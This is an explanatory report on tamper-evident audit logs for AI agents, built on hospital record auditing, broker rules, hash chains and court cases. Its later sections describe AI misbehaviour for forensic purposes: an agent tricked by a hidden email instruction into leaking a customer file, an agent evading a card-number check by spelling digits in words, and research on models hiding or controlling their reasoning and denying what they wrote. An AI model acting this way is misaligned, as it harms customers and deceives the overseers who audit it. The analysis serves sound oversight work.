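The simplest way to protect a log is to give most users no way to change it. For HHS OIG's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013), the US health department's inspector general sent a questionnaire to 864 hospitals that had received federal payments for using electronic records, and 95% replied. Of the hospitals, 44% said they could delete their audit logs, 33% said they could disable them and 11% said they could edit them.

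The hospitals said that only certain people, such as system administrators, had these powers. But one vendor told the inspectors that any software programmer could delete the log.

A log should at least record when it is switched off. In the survey, 61% of hospitals said that their logs did so. The other 39% may have had nothing to record, because most hospitals did not report being able to disable the log.

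These figures are old, and the inspectors did not check the hospitals' answers. From October 2013, certified record systems had to prevent anyone from altering or deleting the log, and prevent unauthorised users from disabling it. The log had to be on by default, but hospitals did not have to keep it on. The inspector general recommended closing this gap, and the office that oversees certification agreed to propose a change.

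Access limits always leave somebody with access. A firm can send an agent's log entries to a separate computer, where the agent's account can add entries but not change them. This stops the agent from deleting its own log, but the second computer's administrator still has access to it.

### Append-only storage

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. From 1997, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 required US brokers to use it for any records they kept electronically. The rule covers a broker's own books, such as its daily record of purchases and sales, and is separate from the CAT. The required format is called WORM ("write once, read many"), and the SEC had optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind.

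The write-once, read-many (WORM) rule did not suit the way brokers work, according to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). Brokers' business systems change with every trade, so many brokers copied snapshots into a separate WORM system that they used for nothing else. The snapshots were hard to search. Regulators usually asked for records from the business systems, and SEC staff turned to the WORM copy only when they suspected that someone had altered a record. The copy was still worth keeping, because staff could compare it with the working records to detect falsification.

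In 2022 the SEC amended its rule so that brokers may instead keep records in their ordinary business systems, if those systems can recreate the original of any record that someone modifies or deletes. Brokers had to comply with the amended rule by May 2023. Trade groups had wanted a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls", but the SEC refused because it wanted a specific outcome that it could test.

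The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the duty under this alternative applies only to the required daily record, not to each version made during the day. A figure that staff enter in the morning and replace by evening may leave no trace. An agent can do a great deal in a day, so a firm that copies this rule should treat each log entry as final from the moment the software writes it.

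With either method, the broker still runs the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a design for agent records, points out that an append-only log controlled by the operator may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

With a hash chain, an auditor can detect an edit from the log itself. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before:

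h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Take the last part of the approved email's log, with invented and shortened hashes in the final column:

```
1 | 14:06:02 | email draft | text 51fa, HELD       | 3a7c
2 | 14:06:55 | approval    | by m.ortiz, text 51fa | b018
3 | 14:07:01 | email sent  | text 51fa, delivered  | 66e2
4 | 14:07:03 | task closed | from j.lee            | d95f
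```

Suppose the email causes trouble, and someone changes the name in entry 2 from m.ortiz to j.lee. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning finds:

| Entry | Hash in the log | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3a7c | 3a7c |
| 2 | b018 | 47d1 |
| 3 | 66e2 | f20b |
| 4 | d95f | 8ac4 |

Nobody touched entries 3 and 4, but their hashes no longer match because each hash depends on the one before it. The first mismatch shows where the edit is, but not who made it or what the original name was. If the editor also replaces b018 with 47d1, the first mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the edit, they have to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

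*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a system that decides what agents may do, adds a sequence number to each log entry. Its checking program can then report whether it found a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry or an altered entry.

### Two changes that a hash chain misses

Someone can cut off the end of the log. If they delete entries 3 and 4, the remaining hashes, 3a7c and b018, still form a valid chain. The log then looks as if Ortiz approved the email and the agent never sent it.

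Bindschaedler and colleagues found this weakness when they tested their Agent Flight Recorder. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected the changes at nine positions but not at the last entry. Someone who removed the last fifty entries would also leave a valid chain.

Anyone who can write to the log can also rebuild the chain, because the hash function is public. They can change entry 2 and then replace the later hashes with 47d1, f20b and 8ac4, which produces a valid chain in which Lee approved the email. The Flight Recorder takes about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) to write an entry, so rebuilding a million entries at that speed would take about 48 seconds.

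Both tricks fail if someone keeps a copy of the last hash, d95f, where the editor can't change it. The shortened chain ends in b018 and the rebuilt one in 8ac4, so neither matches the copy. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only an outside copy can expose a complete rewrite by someone with full access.

Sharif's proposed audit format has a related gap. Each session starts a new chain whose first entry has no link to anything earlier, so deleting an entire session leaves every other chain intact. Sharif recommends, but does not require, storing a final hash of each session in a separate append-only system, which would reveal the deletion.

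### Signatures and changing keys

A digital signature makes rebuilding harder. The logging software signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can still compute 8ac4 but can't sign it. Signatures don't stop an intruder from deleting the most recent entries, because the entries that remain still have valid signatures.

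Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of agent logs on a scale from 0 to 3: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They say outsiders can verify logs at the top level without relying on the original system. This overstates the protection if the operator holds the private key, because the operator can rebuild the chain and sign it again. The scale has no separate level for a copy held outside the firm.

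The security of signatures also depends on which part of the system holds the key. In Sharif's format, signatures are optional and the agent signs with its own key, so an intruder who takes over the agent may be able to sign false entries. Keeping the key in a separate logging service would be safer.

An intruder who steals a fixed key can also re-sign old entries. Forward integrity, which Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined in 1997, is the property that a break-in today does not let anyone secretly alter yesterday's entries. One way to achieve it is to keep changing the key:

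1. The software uses a secret key, k(1), to compute a check code for the first entry.
2. It computes the next key as k(2) = H(k(1)), and erases k(1).
3. It repeats this for every entry, while a trusted person keeps a copy of k(1) elsewhere.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and prevents an intruder from reading earlier log entries or changing them without detection. Each entry has its own key, which is computed from the previous key in a way that can't be reversed. An intruder who arrives at entry 1,000 finds only k(1000) and cannot use it to compute k(999). A trusted person who holds the first key, k(1), can compute all the others and check the whole log.

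The intruder can still write false entries after the break-in. The method also depends on the software erasing its old keys, and a firm that planned to falsify its log could keep them.

### Copies held outside the firm

Detecting changes by the firm itself requires someone outside the firm to hold evidence. The firm can send that party the latest hash at regular intervals, which is called anchoring. Sending every entry would also work, but it could expose sensitive data. With anchoring, the firm still has to keep a protected copy of the entries, because nobody can recover them from a hash.

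The interval between hashes also matters. If the firm sends a hash at noon and another at one o'clock, then at 12:59 it can still rewrite anything recorded since noon. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that, for an agent that takes one action per second, sending a hash every 100 entries leaves 100 seconds of records exposed, and sending one every 1,000 entries leaves about 17 minutes exposed.

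The system stores its hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Writing to the blockchain once for every 100 entries would cost a projected $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These projections use measured processing requirements but assumed fees and currency prices.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once (WORM) storage sufficient for internal audits. They see a public blockchain as justified when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Companies that can agree on an auditor or a timestamping service may find using one cheaper and simpler.

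Example Ltd and the courier could also send each other their latest hashes every hour. If either company then rewrote its earlier entries, the other could prove it. This would not help a customer who suspected the two companies of colluding.

An outside copy also guards against a fork, in which a firm keeps two versions of its log and shows them to different people. Each version is a valid chain, so checking only one won't reveal the fork. Auditors have to compare the hashes they were given with each other, or check them against a shared record that shows everyone the same hashes.

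### Proving one entry among a million

To prove that an entry belongs to a hash chain, a firm has to supply everything from that entry to the end. This is slow for a long log, and the later entries may concern other customers. A tree-shaped log avoids the problem. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root:

```
a = H(e1)    b = H(e2)    c = H(e3)    d = H(e4)
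      P = H(a, b)               Q = H(c, d)
                 root = H(P, Q)
```

Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants proof that e2, Ortiz's approval, belongs to the log. The firm supplies e2 and the two hashes a and Q. The auditor computes b from e2, P from a and b, and the root from P and Q. If the result matches the auditor's root, e2 belongs to the log, and the auditor can confirm this without seeing the other three entries.

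Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A proof for one entry in a log of a million entries (about 2<sup>20</sup>) therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

This structure is a Merkle tree, which was already well known when Crosby and Wallach adapted it to growing logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They estimate that proving one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype could add 1,750 events per second using one processor core, far more than the one event every four seconds or so logged by the neonatal unit that Li and colleagues studied.

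Their design also lets an auditor compare two roots from different days. The firm supplies a small part of the tree, and the auditor uses it to recompute both roots and confirm that the newer log contains all the older entries unchanged. A firm that had replaced last week's entries could not supply such a proof.

A patient who asks for every entry about their own chart also needs to know that none is missing, which proofs that each returned entry is genuine can't show. Crosby and Wallach add a summary to each branch of the tree so that an auditor can check that the branches left out of the search results contain nothing relevant.

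These protections work only if somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the operator knows nobody will check a particular entry, the log is by definition not tamper-evident, whatever its structure.

### Tests on agent logs

The Agent Flight Recorder combines several of these methods. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a tree for every 100 of them. It then combines each tree's root with the result for the previous batch, R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)), where M(t) is the new root. Only R(t) and a link to the previous anchor go to the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how often each stage exposed four kinds of tampering:

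| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An ordinary log revealed none of the tampering. The hash trees revealed changes to the last entry because the recorder had already saved that entry's hash in a completed batch. This check fails if an intruder can also replace the saved hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

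Writing an entry took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log. Each entry used 512 bytes instead of 272, so a million entries would fill about half a gigabyte. Roughly one entry in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also had to prepare an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest preparing anchors in the background.

Most of these tests used synthetic data, with only 38 events from real coding agents. None compared a blockchain with signed logs or timestamping services, so the results do not show that a blockchain is better than the alternatives.

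The Aegis checkpoint also signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with delays under 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and under 23.1 for 99%. These figures include sending each call to the checkpoint, checking it for signs of danger and applying the firm's policies. The Flight Recorder's results suggest that hashing accounts for a tiny part of the delay, although the two systems ran different software.

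Nian and colleagues also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of which they classed as critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. None were defects in the projects' logs, but an attacker who can run commands through such a tool may also be able to reach a log or signing key on the same computer. The scan examined code rather than running systems, and only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues built both the scanner and Aegis, and they say independent replication would strengthen their case.

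### Deleting data without breaking the chain

A firm may have a legal duty to erase a customer's data, but deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. Sharif's solution replaces the entry with a marker, called a tombstone, that contains the original entry's hash. The checking program then accepts that hash in place of one computed from the entry. But somebody could use a tombstone to remove an inconvenient entry. An auditor would see the deletion but could no longer read the entry to judge whether the stated reason for deleting it was true.

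*aiAuthZ* stores sensitive content separately, in encrypted form. The chain covers a hash of the content and the decision that the system made, so the firm can erase the content without breaking the chain. The erasure becomes a new entry. An auditor can still confirm that the system blocked an action after the content is erased.

Someone can still recover short or predictable content from the remaining hash, just as a thief could recover tax numbers from the CAT's stored TIDs. The firm can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the content before hashing it and erasing that value along with the content.

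### "Tamper-proof" products

Such logs are usually more accurately described as "tamper-evident" than as "tamper-proof" or "immutable", the terms vendors and researchers often use. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent a dishonest operator from altering or destroying digital records in its own custody, and aim only to detect such tampering. They also point out in their conference slides that the security of "write only" hardware depends on the device working correctly.

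The security company Cossack Labs describes signed logs that form a hash chain, in which each entry's check value depends on the entry before, and supplies a separate program to verify them. The design is sensible, but a buyer would still need to know who can use the keys, whether anyone outside the firm receives the latest check value, and who runs the verification program.

The answer also depends on who is in dispute. Amazon's CloudTrail service adds linked hashes to its cloud customers' logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that the customer has to trust Amazon, which is a problem in a dispute with Amazon. If Example Ltd were in dispute with its own customer, Amazon would be closer to a neutral party.

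*Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing* (Ullah, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes an "immutable" blockchain record of access to patient data. It illustrates the need with an invented hospital where an intruder alters patients' records for months because the audit system is too slow to process its logs. An immutable log would have preserved the evidence but would not have led anyone to notice the intruder sooner.

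### False entries with valid hashes

Integrity controls protect an entry only after the software writes it. If the mail gateway records "delivered" for an email that never arrived, the hash chain will preserve the mistake. The firm should correct it by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, so that an auditor can see both.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from the Flight Recorder's goals. They suggest that special hardware could prove to an outsider that the checkpoint was running an approved, unmodified program, which would make it harder for the operator to bypass the recorder. They leave this to future work.

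Strong protection can make a false entry more damaging. If a colleague approves the email under Ortiz's login, the entry will list Ortiz as the approver, and every hash and signature will be valid. A disciplinary board that has heard the log is tamper-proof may be less willing to believe that Ortiz was away from the desk.

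## Recording the reason for an action

Even a complete, unaltered log may not show why an agent acted. For example, an entry may show that a support agent sent a customer's whole file to an outside lawyer. The entry would be the same whether the customer had asked for this or a stranger's email had tricked the agent into causing a data breach.

Many hospital and market rules depend on the reason for an action. A nurse may open a neighbour's chart to treat the neighbour, but not out of curiosity. A trader may cancel an order after changing their mind, but may not place one intending to cancel it. An investigator can look for the reason in what the person said at the time, in the circumstances or, with an AI agent, in the text the model wrote while deciding what to do.

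### Break-the-glass access

Some record systems simply ask. Break-the-glass is emergency access to a restricted patient record, which the system allows once the user gives a reason and which it logs for review. The instructions in Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describe one current version:

1. The clinician finds the patient in the organisation's list and clicks "Ask for access".
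2. They choose the option for emergency access for the patient's safety.
3. The system warns them that this is only for emergencies and that the audit trail will record it.
4. They click "Next", and the record stays open to them until they log out.
5. The system emails the patient, if the patient has registered, and the organisation's privacy officer receives a report of all such accesses.

The US HIPAA privacy rule doesn't require any specific restriction of this kind, according to the American Medical Association's *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* Hospitals must take reasonable steps to limit access to what care and services require, but they can choose how.

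Break-the-glass assumes that emergencies are rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, checked this against the access logs of a hospital that made extensive use of exceptions to its normal access rules. They found the exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". A privacy officer who receives a handful of reports a week can ask about each one, but will probably skim a list of hundreds.

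Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, studied the reasons that staff gave at São João hospital in Porto. Portuguese law lets only a defined group of professionals see patients' genetic reports. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning and had to pick a ready-made reason or type their own. By the end of 2012, staff outside the group had tried 5,608 times. They gave up after the warning 2,537 times (45%) and went ahead 3,071 times, for these reasons:

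| Reason | Accesses |
|---|---|
| Ready-made: the user needs to see the report urgently | 1,229 (40%) |
| Ready-made: the user belongs, or should belong, to the authorised group | 834 (27%) |
| Typed by the user | 1,008 (33%) |

About half of the typed reasons were that the user was the patient's doctor and had requested the test. Another 57 were that the user belonged to the authorised group, which was already an option on the menu. Six were blank, although the system should have required an answer.

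The three heaviest users each gave the same reason almost every time. One claimed urgency for 134 of 137 accesses, another claimed to belong in the group for all 131, and the third typed that they had requested the test for 124 of 126. A reviewer can learn very little about one patient from a reason that someone has given 131 times. The user might be snooping, or might be a specialist whom nobody had added to the list. Staff outside the group made 91% of all attempts, so Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the hospital review the list as well as the users.

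The warning may have stopped some improper accesses, but the 45% figure probably overstates how many. The user who always claimed to belong in the group also backed out of 128 attempts, and may sometimes have closed the window and tried again.

Australia's national health record system, My Health Record, lets patients restrict their records and lets clinicians override the restriction in an emergency. The agency that runs the system logs every override, so what clinics say about emergency access can be compared with an independent record. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used the override in 2022, according to the logs. Its report, *My Health Record Emergency Access*, found that 65% of respondents said they had not used it and only 37 respondents gave the right number of uses.

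The law allows the override when there is a serious threat to somebody's safety and asking for consent is impracticable, or when there is a serious threat to public health. When the OAIC asked for reasons, more than 63% of respondents chose none that met these conditions. Many said the patient had consented, which made an emergency override unnecessary. Some staff had used the override to open their own records. An earlier national audit had found a similar problem. According to Government News, monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 the following March, and only 8.2% of those were for the intended purpose.

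Stated reasons are more useful when a reviewer can check them. If a doctor types "I requested this test", the reviewer can look for the request in the laboratory's records, but if the doctor selects "urgent", there may be nothing to compare it with. A hospital could therefore ask for a reason that refers to another record, such as a test or an appointment. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) points out that asking for a reason at every access would burden staff. Software can infer many reasons from data the hospital already holds.

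### Arguing intent from a pattern of orders

Traders who plan to cancel an order don't usually write this down, and no exchange asks them for a reason. In a spoofing case, the regulator therefore has to argue from the orders themselves. In the earlier example, a trader cancelled a large sell order just after a small buy order went through. One such cancellation proves little. But suppose that the regulator collects three months of the same trader's large orders and finds this (the figures are invented):

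| | Placed opposite a small order | Placed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders | 400 | 300 |
| Cancelled | 398 | 120 |
| Cancelled within two seconds of the small order's execution | 380 | Not applicable |

The trader cancels 40% of large orders in ordinary trading but nearly all of them when a small order is waiting on the other side. The trader is unlikely to have changed their mind 380 times just after getting what they wanted. A defence lawyer might reply that many honest firms offer to buy and sell at the same time, and withdraw one offer when somebody accepts the other. The regulator would answer that such a firm has little reason to make one offer 40 times as large as the other.

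To make this argument, the regulator needs a record of the trader's ordinary behaviour for comparison, and has to include the orders that don't fit the pattern. Barkow and Riely (2021), in *Responding To Fraud Charges Based On Trade Data Analytics*, advise defence lawyers to check whether the government left out less profitable trades, and whether luck or skill would explain the pattern equally well. They say many cases built on trading patterns end during the investigation because further work disproves the initial theory.

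### The insider-trading case against Christopher Clark

Insider trading raises the same difficulty, because a well-timed purchase is illegal only if the buyer misused confidential information. In December 2020, the SEC charged Christopher Clark, a Virginia mortgage broker, and his brother-in-law William Wright, the corporate controller of the company CEB (SEC, *Christopher Clark and William Wright*, 2020). Regulators' surveillance databases had flagged Clark's trades, according to *SEC Takes Rare Court Loss in Insider Trading Case* (Michaels, 2021).

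Clark had bought call options, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price and so pay off if the price rises far enough. To fund the purchases, he emptied his wife's retirement account, borrowed at 9% interest and took out a loan against his car. He spent $33,050 and made a profit of $245,230 after CEB announced a merger with another company, Gartner. The SEC's difficulty was the timing:

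| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2016 | CEB's board discusses Gartner's interest in a merger |
| 3 November | Wright and CEB's chief accounting officer exchange emails about how a change of control would affect their stock options |
| 9 December | The board accepts Gartner's price, and Clark starts buying call options |
| 11 December | Wright and the chief accounting officer leave for London, where the officer later says he told Wright about the merger |
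| 5 January 2017 | CEB announces the merger |

On 13 December 2021, after the SEC had presented its evidence, Judge Claude Hilton dismissed the case against Clark without sending it to the jury. Wright had already settled. A&O Shearman's *Federal Court Dismisses SEC Insider Trading Case* (2021) lists what the SEC had: suspicious trades, a close relationship with an insider, and contacts between the two men that matched the trading. The SEC had no message or testimony showing that Wright gave Clark a tip, and no direct evidence that Wright knew about the merger by 9 December. According to the chief accounting officer's testimony, Wright learned of it at least two days after Clark's first purchase. The judge noted that Clark had often speculated on CEB's shares and was not desperate for money.

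*The SEC is pushing the limits of insider trading enforcement* (deNeve and Quinn, 2022), by two defence lawyers, called the ruling a serious blow to the SEC's use of data analytics. However, an appeals court reversed it in February 2023. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Christopher Clark*, Judge Quattlebaum (2023), writing for the court, accepted that there was no direct evidence of a tip but held that a jury could reasonably infer one. Wright had told recruiters in a January email that he had been working on the merger on 8 December, the day before Clark's purchases began. Clark had bought CEB call options only once before, in 2008. He had also told the FBI that he and his son never discussed their CEB trades, and admitted at trial that this was untrue.

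*4th Circuit Panel Denies Rehearing In SEC's Appeal In Insider Trading Suit* (Mealey's, 2023) reports that the court refused a rehearing in April, so the reversal stood. The court did not find Clark liable, and Quattlebaum stressed that a jury could still decide that Wright had no inside information by 9 December.

Nobody disputed the trading records. The two courts disagreed about what a jury could infer from the other evidence, such as the emails, the loans and the false statement to the FBI. An order database can show exactly when Clark bought his options, but not what Wright knew that day. Similarly, a phone record can show that Clark and Wright spoke for 47 minutes three days after FINRA began investigating, but not what they discussed.

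### An agent's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which nurses and traders rarely do. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and the software around the agent can save it. For the file sent to the lawyer, the text might read: "The lawyer needs the file to settle the refund, so I will attach all of it."

The agent's written reasoning appears to record why it acted, at the time it acted, but it comes from the party whose conduct is in question, as does the reason a doctor types into a break-the-glass box. It may also leave out what mattered most. If a hidden instruction in an email prompted the agent to send the file, the agent might still write only about the refund. A model can also do part of its reasoning without writing it down, so the text can be incomplete even when everything in it is true.

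Recent research suggests this problem is growing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Wang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing anything down, and some common training methods can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The study describes both measures as imperfect but concludes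 that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had found that models had little such control, which was reassuring because a model that cannot shape its written reasoning cannot easily use it to mislead.

The text can also be hard to read. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (roughly, "Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) describes the work of Bronson Schoen, who reads models' reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Schoen found that during training, models began to use certain words, such as "illusions" and "craft", far more often than they appear in ordinary English. Schoen estimated that about two-thirds of the time, the meaning was too vague to determine.

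According to the same article, if a user asks the model why it keeps writing "illusions", it replies that it never used the word, even though its saved reasoning contains it. The article describes this second-hand, without a transcript, and the stakes are trivial. The denial may not be a lie, since the model may treat its reasoning and its replies as separate channels. But an investigator who relied on that answer would wrongly conclude that the model had never used the word. The same could happen if a firm asked an agent whether it had considered deleting a file.

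### Checking the reasoning against other records

Reasoning text is still useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitoring it will miss some misbehaviour, but they recommend doing so alongside other safety methods because a model may reveal an intention to misbehave. Reasoning text can help an investigator in the same way. If the agent that got a card number past a policy check by spelling it out in words wrote "The check blocks digits, so I will use words" in its reasoning, the investigator knows to look for a spelled-out number and can confirm it by reading the stored email.

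An admission like this deserves more weight than an excuse, because text written to make the agent look good would probably leave it out. Innocent-sounding reasoning is much weaker evidence, particularly if the model can reason without writing it down or can control what it writes.

In either case, the reasoning counts as evidence of why the agent acted when records that the agent did not write support it. For the file sent to the lawyer, an investigator might check three statements:

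| Statement in the agent's reasoning | Record to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Lee asked me to send the file" | Lee's saved instruction | Contradicted, because Lee asked the agent only to confirm a refund |
| "An email from the lawyer requests the whole file" | The mail server's copy of the email | Supported |
| "The refund depends on the file" | The firm's refund policy | Contradicted, because the policy doesn't mention files |

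The supported statement gives the investigator a reason to find out who really sent the email. The false statement about Lee is also useful because it shows that the agent went beyond its instruction. If the reasoning had included "I did not notice the card number in the file", the investigator would have had no record to check it against and could have given it little weight.

Even when the records support an agent's stated reason, that reason may not have caused the action. The mail server's copy proves that the agent received the request, but the agent might have sent the file anyway. A firm can test this by running the same agent again with one thing changed, which a hospital cannot do with a nurse. Suppose the firm runs the task 20 times with the email and 20 times without it, using dummy tools so that nothing leaves the firm. If the agent sends the file in 18 of the runs with the email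 and in none of the runs without it, the email very probably caused the action. The firm can run this test only if it has saved everything the agent read and can still use the same version of the model.

These checks are hardest when the action looks normal. Monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, according to research covered in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026). If the agent had sent the file to the right lawyer for a bad reason, every outside record would look ordinary, and the investigator would have only the agent's own account of its reason.

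Better training may help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their own output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models where it had deteriorated. Reasoning that matches the output more closely would be more useful to investigators, although it could still omit the email that prompted the action.

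A firm that saves the reasoning should label it as the agent's own statement and keep it separate from the entries that other software writes. The software should capture the text as the model produces it, because the agent may make up a new explanation if someone requests one a week later. For risky actions, the firm could also require a break-the-glass reason that software can check. Before sending a customer's file, the agent would have to cite the instruction to send it, and the gateway would block the file unless it found that instruction in a record the agent cannot edit.

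## Searching the records for misconduct

An investigator can weigh the reasons for an action only after noticing it. Nearly every entry in an audit trail records ordinary work, and someone has to find the few that don't. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018) says that monitoring software analysed over 30 million accesses to its patient records a day on average. Even a large privacy office could read only a tiny fraction of them.

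In its 2013 survey, HHS OIG found that nearly all the hospitals had the recommended audit functions but might not be using them fully.

### Complaints and famous patients

The easiest searches start with a patient's name. If a patient complains that a neighbour seems to know about their operation, the privacy office can look up every access to that one chart. Fabbri and LeFevre studied a week of record accesses at the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 employees opened the records of 124,000 patients. There were about 500,000 distinct employee-patient pairs, or an average of four employees per patient, so a complaint can narrow a search from millions of entries to a short list of names.

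But a patient has to suspect something before complaining. If a neighbour reads the patient's chart and keeps quiet, the patient has no reason to suspect it unless the hospital notifies patients when someone opens their records.

Hospitals can also check every access to the records of famous patients. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2018 Vanderbilt University Medical Center began showing staff a warning and asking for a reason when they opened the record of a celebrity or public figure. This is manageable because few patients are famous and few employees need to see their records.

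Security Magazine cites a 2019 report in which 74% of unauthorised access by insiders was to the records of people in the employee's own household. Access to the records of high-profile and confidential patients came second. These figures include only detected accesses, and hospitals are more likely to detect the kinds they search for.

### Rules about relatives, colleagues and neighbours

A hospital can find snooping on ordinary patients by comparing its access log with its staff records. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that does this to flag access to the records of co-workers, relatives and neighbours.

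Vanderbilt had four such rules in 2017. They flagged an access if the employee and the patient had the same surname, worked in the same department, lived at the same address or lived within half a mile of each other. Yan and colleagues counted the alerts over 56 working days:

| Rules that the access triggered | Average alerts per day |
|---|---|
| Same surname | 197 |
| Neighbours | 140 |
| Same surname, same address and neighbours | 43 |
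| Same department | 29 |
| Same surname and neighbours | 25 |
| Same surname and same address | 15 |
| Same address | 11 |

This comes to about 460 alerts a day. If an employee's accesses to one patient on one day count as a single access, there were about 192,000 a day, so the rules flagged roughly one in 400.

Most alerts are false alarms. Two people called Smith may be strangers, and a nurse may properly treat a neighbour. The rules also miss some obvious suspects, such as a patient's former spouse with a different surname and address.

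*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tried to measure how well such rules work, using 8 million accesses from one week. The researchers checked the flagged accesses against five simple clinical reasons and found an innocent explanation for 16% to 43% of them. These are minimum figures, because five reasons can't cover everything that hospital staff do, and an access that matches none of them is not necessarily improper.

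Some flags also came up more often than the researchers' theoretical estimate. This could be because of curiosity, or because hospital employees and their families often go to the employee's own hospital for treatment.

### Choosing which alerts to check

A privacy office usually has more alerts than it can investigate. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports about 1.8 million accesses and more than 30,000 alerts of all types per workday at Vanderbilt. Almost 80% of the accesses were repeats, where an employee reopened the same patient's record on the same day, so combining repeats is an easy way to reduce the work.

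Yan and colleagues simulated a policy of checking the most serious alerts first. It performed very poorly, because employees who knew the order could snoop where nobody would check. Policies that varied the order at random did better.

The 2019 study gives some idea of how many checks would be enough to deter people. In its model, an employee who looks up a patient with the same surname gains 400 points if nobody checks and loses 2,000 if somebody does. If p is the probability of a check, the employee gains on average only if

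400 × (1 − p) > 2,000 × p

This holds when p is below one in six, so Vanderbilt could remove the incentive by checking about 33 of the 197 daily surname alerts. The same calculation for all seven alert types gives about 72 checks a day, out of 460 alerts.

The points are based on an expert's judgement, and a nurse who is curious about a record is unlikely to make this calculation. But the model suggests that a hospital can deter snooping without checking every alert, as long as staff believe the checks are happening.

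Warnings can help as well. At Vanderbilt, users decided not to open the record after 18.6% of warnings. Some of them may have had a good reason to open it, so each warning risks hindering patient care. In tests on Vanderbilt's logs, a combination of warnings and audits that took this risk into account still served the hospital better than audits alone.

### Explanation-based auditing

Instead of searching for suspicious accesses, a hospital can remove the ones with an innocent explanation and examine what is left. Fabbri and LeFevre call this explanation-based auditing. An access counts as explained if a path through the hospital's data links the patient to the employee who opened the record. Consider some invented entries:

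```
ACCESS LOG
1 | 09:42 | nurse RN-20417 | patient 00583126
2 | 10:05 | doctor DR-118  | patient 00583126
3 | 13:30 | nurse RN-33902 | patient 00583126

APPOINTMENTS
10:00 | patient 00583126 | doctor DR-118
```

A database query can find the accesses that an appointment explains:

```
SELECT log.entry, appointments.time
FROM   log, appointments
WHERE  log.patient = appointments.patient
AND    log.user    = appointments.doctor
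```

The first condition finds appointments for the patient whose record somebody opened. The second requires the doctor in the appointment to be the person who opened the record. Only entry 2 meets both. Without the second condition, the query would return all three entries because the patient had an appointment with somebody, but that appointment would not explain why nurse RN-33902 opened the chart.

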